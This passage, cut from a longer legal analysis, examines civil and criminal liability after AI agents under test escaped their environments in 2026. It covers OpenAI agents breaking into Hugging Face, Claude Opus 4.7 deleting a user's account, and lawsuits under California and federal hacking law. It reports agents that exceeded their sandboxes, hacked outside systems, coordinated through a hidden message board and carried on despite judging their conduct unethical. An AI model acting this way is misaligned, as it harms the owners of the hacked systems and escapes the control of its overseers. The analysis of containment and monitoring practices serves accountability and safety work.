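Anthropic has also admitted to a mistake in training Mythos 5. It made two versions, one of which had practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure instead of getting around an obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out those tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. A claimant would likely cite this decision. In Anthropic's defence, the drop in test scores was within the variation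 it had seen between earlier training runs, and it had some evidence, which it now discounts, that the tasks made models lazy.

Anthropic investigated itself and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. But in its revised judgement it accepts more of the blame, which is more believable than a finding that the contractor was at fault. METR is also investigating, under an agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are wider than those OpenAI allowed METR in the Hugging Face case.

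A court could accept both explanations, because either a sealed network or a model that stopped in time would have prevented the harm. Under American negligence law, a careless defendant does not escape liability just because someone else was careless too, although states differ on how they divide the damages.

### Who controlled what, and what the contracts say

Anthropic and the institute have published enough to show how control was divided in their tests. Meta and Google have not.

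| | Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments | The institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Filters against hacking | Anthropic ran its models without them | The institute tested without them, using access that the developers supplied |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | The institute |
| Scenario and targets | Irregular | The institute |
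| Internet connection | Irregular left it open, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | The institute turned it on deliberately |
| Monitoring | Both companies could have checked the records sooner | The institute |

Control of the filters is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A tester can run a model without safeguards only if the developer provides it that way. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, so it evidently has a say in both. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests. A developer that agrees to remove a model's filters has good reason to ask where the model will run and who will monitor it.

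Anthropic did not ask enough about third-party evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company writes that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents disclosed in July, because the models were in someone else's environment. It also concedes that a major security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Irregular had difficulty with monitoring because its logs are full of attacks that the models are supposed to carry out, while attacks that went astray occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

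Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- Put limits in the form of instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
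- Monitor runs as they happen, and end any that leave the agreed scope.

All of this is ordinary, and either side could have insisted on it earlier. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, though Irregular still argues that some realistic tests need that access.

Contracts could shift the cost between developer and tester through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other, such as damages owed to an outsider. **The contracts between Irregular and its customers are not public, and neither are the institute's agreements with developers**, so it is unknown whether they contain indemnities, which side would pay, or up to what amount. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that concerns repairs and is not a promise to pay anyone.

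Contracts between developers and testers do not bind the victim. If the tile wholesaler wins its case against the developer, the developer has to pay, even if the testing firm has agreed to cover such losses. The developer then has to recover the money from the tester. If the tester is a small firm, the developer can recover only what the firm's assets and insurance will cover. Recovering money from a foreign government tester can also be difficult, because American courts generally treat foreign governments as immune from suit, with some exceptions.

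### How quickly and fully each party disclosed

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four developers about the break-ins in late July. The dates Anthropic gives suggest that it had found its own cases first and alerted Irregular. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew by | Public announcement |
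|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not public | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not public | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| UK institute's test | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August |

Anthropic was the quickest of Irregular's customers to publish and has released the most, including a transcript of the PyPI attack. But its first report did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account, and it accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic now regrets. Anthropic published within a week, before it understood what had happened. That was reasonable despite the later corrections, because by the end of July other developers had reason to check their own records.

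Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only when journalists had the story. Meta acknowledged a report in The Information, and Google acknowledged one in The Wall Street Journal about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google about the incident. Google explained its silence by pointing to how the model behaved, but the three companies whose systems Gemini entered might care more about the intrusion itself. A warning could also have helped other organisations with passwords in public repositories.

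Irregular knew about all of its customers' cases but left each customer to announce its own. Its August post says it waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not, so either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or it added that line to the post later.

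## The California lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face are before the San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first, and California's attorney general filed the second seven weeks later. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that nobody seems to have previously sued an AI developer publicly over damage done by its own rogue systems. Neither plaintiff is a company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, and neither is claiming damages.

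| | LASST's suit | The state's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same two, plus "Does 1–100" |
| Claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices, including breach of the state's computer crime law | Public nuisance and unfair competition |
| Remedies sought | Injunctions and legal fees | Abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and surrender of profits |
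| Latest status | No publicly reported motion or ruling by early December | No reported response in court or ruling by 17 November |

OpenAI Group PBC runs the business, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The "Does" are placeholders that let the state add defendants whose names it learns later.

### How LASST can sue over someone else's computers

Section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer crime law, lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue for losses from a violation. LASST owned nothing that the agents touched, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because of the word "unlawful", a plaintiff can rely on a breach of almost any other statute, including one it could not enforce directly. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court let the company Stop Youth Addiction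 sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, a crime under the Penal Code.

Until voters changed the rule in 2004, anyone could bring such a case on behalf of the public. A private plaintiff now has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because the attack took up "dozens of hours" of staff time, which went to briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public instead of to other projects. It had given three briefings when it sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

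This argument has good support in California. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed the California Medical Association to sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy on referrals. The court held that staff time counts as lost money or property if an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission, but not if it spends it preparing the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. That ruling does not bind California's courts on state law.

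OpenAI can still argue that LASST diverted no resources. Informing regulators about dangerous technology is close to the group's ordinary work, and a court might see the briefings as preparation for the suit. The medical association also represented doctors whom Aetna's policy directly affected, while LASST has no comparable link to Hugging Face. If three briefings are enough to give it standing, almost any advocacy group could sue over any corporate scandal in its field, which is roughly what voters meant to stop in 2004. LASST probably has the stronger argument under the 2023 decision, though its time records will matter.

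### What the computer crime law requires

LASST alleges three violations of section 502. Because the case is civil, it has to prove them only on the balance of probabilities.

- **Access.** OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused someone or something else to access them.
- **Data.** OpenAI took or used data from those computers without permission.
- **Contaminant.** OpenAI introduced a "computer contaminant". The statute's definition includes viruses and worms, but also other instructions designed to alter or transmit information without its owner's permission. LASST points to a malicious dataset that agents uploaded, which caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose production credentials.

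Lack of permission should be the easiest part to prove. Hugging Face had not invited anyone to test its servers, and a user who leaves a password in a public dataset does not give strangers the company's permission to use it. Judges have disagreed over whether a defendant must get past a technical barrier to act "without permission", but the agents got past one when they exploited flaws in the servers.

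The phrase "causes to be accessed" also fits a developer fairly well, because OpenAI started the agents, gave them their tools and chose to run them without the usual filters. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also relies on OpenAI's decision to give the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way.

"Knowingly" is much harder to prove. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act an offence, even if they do not know that it is illegal. A company's knowledge comes from its people, and as far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the agents had finished. LASST pleads that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

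Wilful blindness requires more than carelessness or even recklessness. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI's decision to let the test continue in June is better evidence of this than its decision to restart the tests on 7 July. In June, responders had already seen agents misusing the package server, whereas before the July restart staff had just closed the holes they knew about and presumably expected the repairs to work. LASST would still have to show that someone believed the agents were probably going to enter outsiders' computers.

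OpenAI's failure to run its reasoning monitors on these tests raises the same problem. If internal messages showed that someone left the monitors off to avoid learning what the agents were doing, LASST would have a strong case. If the reason was cost, or nobody thought to turn them on, OpenAI was careless, which section 502 does not punish. LASST may have to obtain internal documents and question staff to establish the reason.

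LASST also alleges that the agents acted "knowingly". It cites the METR study, which found agents whose reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and an OpenAI blog post that quotes another agent calling the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written those words while breaking into Hugging Face on OpenAI's behalf, a court could treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. That rule probably does not apply to software. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, OpenAI is responsible for using the agents, but they have no knowledge that a court could attribute to the company.

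### What the bar on blaming the AI leaves to prove

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code to answer some of these difficulties. The legislature passed the section as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI both developed and used the agents in its test, so LASST argues that the company is responsible for what they did.

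The section removes one defense, but plaintiffs must still prove their case. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else shares the fault. In an ordinary negligence case, the tile wholesaler from the earlier example would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the damage. It would not have to rebut the argument that the agent's unexpected choices relieved the developer of responsibility.

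In LASST's case, OpenAI can concede that its agents' acts count as its own and still deny that anyone acted knowingly. LASST could reply that this is just the barred defence that the AI acted autonomously, since the agents' autonomy is why nobody knew. A court that agreed would remove the knowledge requirement and make developers liable under a hacking statute for break-ins they had tried to prevent. That seems a lot to read into a rule about defences, because knowledge is part of the violation, and the plaintiff has to prove it even if the defendant offers no defence.

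The section's reference to harm "to the plaintiff" may also cause a problem for LASST. The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's harm consists of the hours its employees then chose to spend on the subject. OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply, or that LASST's loss is too remote from anything the AI did.

### LASST's unfairness claim and the order it wants

LASST could win under the UCL's ban on "unfair" practices without proving knowledge. It argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. Lotz notes that the complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST claims that OpenAI was helping to create the danger it was telling others to pay to protect themselves from.

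The unfairness claim may be the better one, although California's appeal courts have not agreed on a single test of unfairness. Some weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, and would therefore consider how easily OpenAI could have sealed its package server. Others require the plaintiff to connect the practice to a policy already expressed in legislation. The computer crime law could supply that policy, but OpenAI would reply that the legislature chose to punish only knowing intrusion, and that LASST should not be able to avoid that limit by presenting its claim as one of unfairness.

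A private plaintiff who wins under the UCL can get an injunction or recover money the defendant took from them, but not damages. LASST paid OpenAI nothing, so it is asking for court orders and its legal fees. One order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through agents it develops or uses. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

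The word "knowingly", which makes the hacking claim difficult, also weakens the proposed order. If another group of agents escaped and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company could say it had not knowingly caused any access and had therefore obeyed the court. Judges are also reluctant to issue orders that amount to "obey the law", since a defendant cannot tell what it has to do differently. An order to keep high-risk tests off the internet, or to stop a test when agents start exchanging hidden messages, would be easier to follow and enforce. LASST has left room for such an order by also requesting any other relief the court thinks proper.

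To get any injunction, LASST has to show that the problem is likely to recur. It relies on incidents that became known after July, including the attack on RubyGems and the intrusions into Australian government websites. OpenAI can cite its new network controls and monitoring as evidence that it is not.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit" but gave no reasons in that statement. OpenAI will probably first file a demurrer, in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. It would most likely challenge standing to sue and the claims about what its employees knew. A judge would probably find it easier to dismiss the case on standing than to rule on the employees' knowledge at this stage.

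### The attorney general's investigation

Rob Bonta does not have to show that the state lost anything, because the 2004 restriction on private plaintiffs does not apply to him. His office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena covered the July attack and other security incidents and risks with OpenAI's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on BBC and Guardian reports. Bonta sued two months later, partly because he considered the company's answers inadequate. OpenAI disputes that they were.

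The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question the other's employees under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. The state needs the records because it wants to show a pattern across more than 80 losses of control and has few details of most of them. The dispute over the subpoenas doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding something. The company may have good reasons to withhold some details, since its messages to affected organisations could describe security flaws they have not fixed. A judge can protect those details by restricting who sees the material.

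The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers' digital security. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT and on 28 September asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The BBC reported that California's suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack.

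### Testing as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an activity or condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Factory smoke drifting over a town is a traditional example. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which the state cites in its complaint, lets authorised public officials have a nuisance abated, meaning stopped or cleaned up.

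California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta named the power grid and medical and financial institutions as possible targets. He argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

California's courts have been fairly open to large nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies whose businesses had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, and required them to help pay to remove it from older houses. The companies' knowledge of the danger was central to that decision. A similar approach would help Bonta, because it is much easier to prove that a company knew an activity was hazardous than that it knew about a particular break-in. OpenAI has been warning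 about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as the complaint points out, and it tested the models because it thought they might be dangerous.

OpenAI's best objection is that a series of break-ins is not a public nuisance, even if each one is wrongful. The agents entered the systems of particular organisations, and those organisations could bring their own claims. Most Californians have suffered no interference so far, and the harms the state fears most, such as an attack on a hospital or the grid, have not happened. Some courts elsewhere have also refused to extend nuisance law to modern business risks. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

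The state can answer that some of the targets served a very wide public. RubyGems supplies code to many applications, so a successful attack on it could have reached people who had never heard of it. But that answer relies heavily on harm that could have happened, and although courts can act against a threatened nuisance, they usually want the threat to be fairly certain. Much may depend on whether OpenAI's agents escape again now that the company has changed its controls, since another escape would considerably strengthen the case for abatement and a clean record would weaken it.

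### Were OpenAI's assurances misleading?

Bonta's other claim is under the UCL. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with safeguards that included robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. According to the state, these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were insufficient.

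A statement can violate the UCL if it was likely to deceive reasonable people. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on what it said, which makes this claim quite different from LASST's hacking claim. OpenAI could be liable for an employee's inaccurate description of the monitoring even if the employee gave it in good faith.

OpenAI's August admission that it was not running its reasoning monitors on the hacking tests is good evidence for the state if it contradicts what OpenAI had earlier told the public. The exact wording of those earlier assurances will matter, but the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases them. A statement such as "We monitor every test" would be a factual claim, and the events of July showed that it would have been false. A promise of "robust" safeguards is vaguer, and courts often treat such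 language as a general boast not meant to be taken literally. OpenAI did have a sandbox with network controls, and saying that a company has safeguards does not guarantee that they will work.

OpenAI could also argue that ordinary customers did not care how it tested a research prototype they would never use. The state could reasonably reply that people who trusted the company with their data had some interest in whether it could control its tests, because agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

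Breaking an internal policy is not illegal in itself, but if OpenAI had advertised the policy to the public, breaking it would support the claim that the company's statements were misleading.

### How the count of violations sets the penalty

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and only public officials can collect it. At the maximum, OpenAI would owe $2.5 million for 1,000 violations and $2.5 billion for a million. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so courts decide this for each type of case.

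Here are some possible ways of counting, using figures from the incidents. The last row is hypothetical.

| What the court counts as one violation | Approximate number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the July attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each person who received a misleading assurance | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

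Counting each recorded action as a separate violation seems unlikely to succeed, since all of them were part of one intrusion. The large sums come from the claim about OpenAI's assurances, because a company can repeat one misleading sentence to a very large audience. The state therefore has a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI said about its tests, even though the attack gets most of the publicity.

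In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted roughly 275,000 misleading marketing communications by Johnson & Johnson and fined the company $1,250 for each, half the maximum. In 2022 an appeals court removed some of them from the count and upheld about $302 million in penalties. The judge in OpenAI's case would also have to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the company can afford. Penalties in the billions are therefore possible in theory, but they would require proof that misleading statements reached a vast number of people and a judge willing to set a high penalty per violation.

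Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the prototype behind most of the attack was never on sale. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, writes that the suit seeks "monetary damages", but the title of the complaint lists civil penalties and equitable relief. Civil penalties go into public funds, so victims such as Hugging Face would get none of that money.

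### Does the suit single OpenAI out?

Pusateri replied that the state is singling OpenAI out, an argument that relies on other developers having found the same problem in their own models. He added that most of the cases OpenAI had identified were low in severity, with little or no impact.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside organisations, as described above, but a company cannot usually defend itself by showing that others did the same thing and escaped prosecution. Those incidents could still help OpenAI in a limited way, because a judge may be less likely to find its failure unreasonable or its general assurances misleading if even careful developers failed to contain their models.

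Plaintiffs also have reasons to sue OpenAI first. Its July attack involved hundreds of agents, came after warnings in May and June, and took place on machines the company controlled. If the nuisance theory succeeds, it would not be limited to OpenAI, and the other developers would have to expect similar claims.

### The frontier AI law missing from the caption

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance section of the Civil Code. It does not cite SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. Press accounts of the suit also describe only nuisance and unfair competition claims. The omission seems surprising at first, because the legislature wrote SB 53 for companies like OpenAI and put the attorney general in charge of enforcing it.

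SB 53 could still be used in the case through the UCL, because a breach of it would be an "unlawful" practice. But Bonta has not based his suit on it, plausibly because SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk and the known damage from the July attack was modest. Nuisance and unfair competition claims let him challenge the testing without proving that it came close to a catastrophe. They also fit what he said at the press conference, that the law on dangerous products is simple "whether it's a car or a toy".

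### Why no hacked company has sued

Hugging Face could bring a more ordinary case because it owns the computers. Section 502 would let it sue directly for its losses, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the agents had altered its systems. It could also ask for legal fees, and it generally has three years to file. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. He said there were "structural reasons" for this but did not explain them in the published remarks.

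Hugging Face may have several reasons not to sue OpenAI. OpenAI is its customer, and the two companies work in the same small industry. Hugging Face's losses may be small compared with the cost of fighting one of the best-funded companies in the world, and in a lawsuit OpenAI's lawyers could closely examine Hugging Face's own security. The companies might also have settled privately, though neither has announced a settlement.

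Smaller victims have less to lose commercially but also less money for lawyers. Section 502 expressly covers deleting or altering data, so a business like the tile wholesaler would not have to argue that its order records were property, as it would in a negligence claim. It would still have to prove that the developer acted knowingly. If it could prove only carelessness, it would have to rely on negligence, and neither California suit asks the court to decide what a developer owes outsiders under negligence law.

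## Criminal liability: US hacking law and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Federal prosecutors can bring a hacking case even if the hacked company would rather not sue. Some of the victims are federal agencies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has cited recent attacks on the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). But the FBI had not announced an investigation by late September.

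Prosecutors would most likely use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, which dates from the 1980s. Most of the relevant offences require intentional access, which prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. This is harder than what LASST has to show in California, which is that OpenAI acted knowingly.

### Three mental states in the CFAA

A person acts **intentionally** when they mean to do something, and **knowingly** when they are aware of the facts that matter. They act **recklessly** when they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Someone who never noticed the risk is at most negligent.

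The Act combines these in different ways. Four of its offences could apply to an agent that breaks into an outsider's computer:

| Offence | Mental state required | Harm required | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without permission | None beyond obtaining the information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or a command, and intending damage | Damage | 10 years |
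| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without permission, and recklessness about damage | Damage | 5 years |
| Unintended damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without permission | Damage and loss | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximum prison terms for damage apply only if the attack had certain effects, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

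"Damage" means impairing data or a system, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it deleted a user's account during one of Anthropic's tests. If Gemini only looked around after guessing a password, as Google's description suggests, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the offence of obtaining information.

Reckless damage seems to be the charge that best fits a badly run test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards, directs it to exploit software flaws and leaves it with some connection to outside networks.

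However, recklessness is only the second part of the offence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, jurors must first find that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization". If nobody at the developer meant the agent to enter anyone's computer, the jury never reaches the question of recklessness. The offence of unintended damage also requires intentional access without authorization.

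In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act so that people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness would not be committing a crime.

The Justice Department's manual section on CFAA charges (*9-48.000*) also requires prosecutors to have evidence that the accused knew, at the time of the access, what made it unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until a week after they had finished.

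Victims suing under the CFAA would also have to prove intentional access, though on the lower civil standard of proof, because the Act lets them sue only over a violation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could seek damages by arguing recklessness or foreseeability, but neither would replace proof of intentional access. The Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

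### Whether a company intends what its agents do

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any long report on the OpenAI incidents and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

He is right about how it would read. A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly to benefit the company. But that rule, like the one about employees' knowledge in LASST's case, probably does not apply to software. Ohm himself told the hearing that hacking law could be of limited use because it requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

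Former Justice Department lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Kiran Raj, a former senior official there, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". He saw no sign that any developer had told its agents to enter another network. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the department has laws it can use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

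Raj has the better argument under the current text. Zweiback did not explain how prosecutors would prove intentional access, and showing recklessness about damage would not prove it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today".

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support of a prosecution. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He hadn't meant to do any harm, but an appeals court upheld his conviction. The case therefore helps against a developer who says it intended no damage. It doesn't help against one who says it intended no access, because Morris wrote the worm to get into other people's machines. In the other case, a Porsche owner sued in 2021 over a remote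 software update that had unintended effects on the car. The court let the claim proceed, but there too the access was intentional, since Porsche had deliberately sent the update to the cars.

A developer might lose this defence as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. After several incidents, she told Johnson, another would be "at a minimum knowing".

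That depends on what the company has to know. Suppose that an agent gets out in one run in 10,000 and a developer plans 50,000 runs. The developer can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one agent will get out, but doesn't know which one or whose computer it will enter. Courts have generally not treated this sort of statistical knowledge as intent. A construction company, for example, may expect a death somewhere among its many projects without intending to kill anyone. Kajunju's argument is much stronger if one particular test keeps producing break-ins, because the staff who rerun it know roughly what will happen.

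*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, Alston & Bird, also treats earlier incidents as important. A user who tells an agent to hack a stranger is guilty in the ordinary way. If the instructions were vague, the case may depend on how predictable the break-in was. Intent is hard to prove if nobody could have anticipated the break-in, but the firm says ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or repeated signs of trouble could change that. The advisory also discusses wilful blindness, which LASST alleges in its California suit.

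A company's knowledge may be split among its employees. OpenAI's responders identified the agents' message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report large cash transactions, a federal appeals court let the jury combine what several employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to establish an intention that no single employee had, and the CFAA requires intention.

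Amazon brought a civil case against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon for customers using their own accounts. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, including that access could be unauthorised even with the customers' consent. The order against Perplexity is on hold during an appeal. Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity knew its browser was accessing Amazon. A developer that kept a test running after an outsider complained of a break-in would be in a similar position, and its claim that it didn't intend the access would be hard to believe.

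### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". He said the bureau needed to pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish someone who built something lawful that a criminal then altered.

Patel's example does not cover a testing incident, because no criminal altered OpenAI's agents, but his emphasis on purpose suggests that the FBI is unlikely to prioritize these cases. Attorney General Todd Blanche left more room for investigation, saying that the department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

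Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may make an investigation more likely, but it does not expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird point out, and prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

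Existing law covers deliberate attacks that people carry out with AI. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described a model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 credential attacks. Prosecutors could charge that attacker without deciding what the model intended.

### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would change

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties. An operator is whoever puts the agent to work, so a developer that tests its own model is also an operator.

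Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarises the plan as liability for AI firms that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly. 葉 gives more detail, and the wording suggests a lower standard for developers:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. Roll Call's summary suggests that the recklessness has to be the operator's own.
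- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack.
- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could take action against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the Act's hacking offences.

"Reasonable precautions" and "should have known" are terms from negligence law. Negligence, unlike recklessness, doesn't require the developer to have noticed the danger. Federal law rarely makes negligence a crime, so if 葉's summary is accurate, the bill is much tougher on developers than Hawley's talk of recklessness implies. A developer running a hacking test already knows that its agent may be able to hack, since that is what it is testing, so the case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable.

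State attorneys general could matter if federal prosecutors do not pursue a case. The Chinese verb that 葉's report uses for the state officials' power can mean either "sue" or "prosecute". "Sue" seems more likely, since state officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes.

Murphy wants executives to face punishment too, possibly including prison. Prosecutors would usually have to show that an executive personally had the required mental state or helped someone who did. Food law is an exception. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the bill would make executives liable on that basis.

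Responsibility would be harder to divide when an outside firm runs the test. Anthropic was the developer in the tests that Irregular built for it, but both companies might count as operators. An indemnity clause could shift damages from one company to the other, but it could not transfer a prison sentence.

Early reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators "have introduced" it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only plans to introduce it. Neither gives a bill number. Even if Congress passes the bill, prosecutors could not use its new offences against OpenAI for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

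Hawley's remarks at the hearing mixed several legal ideas. He called agents a product and said their makers should be responsible if they build agents "in a reckless kind of way" and cause significant harm, such as shutting down a hospital's emergency room. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wants product-liability standards for developers, which need not depend on recklessness. Ohm recommended strict liability for deaths and serious injuries, and a new right for consumers to sue when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such harm.

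### A developer that ran the test again unchanged

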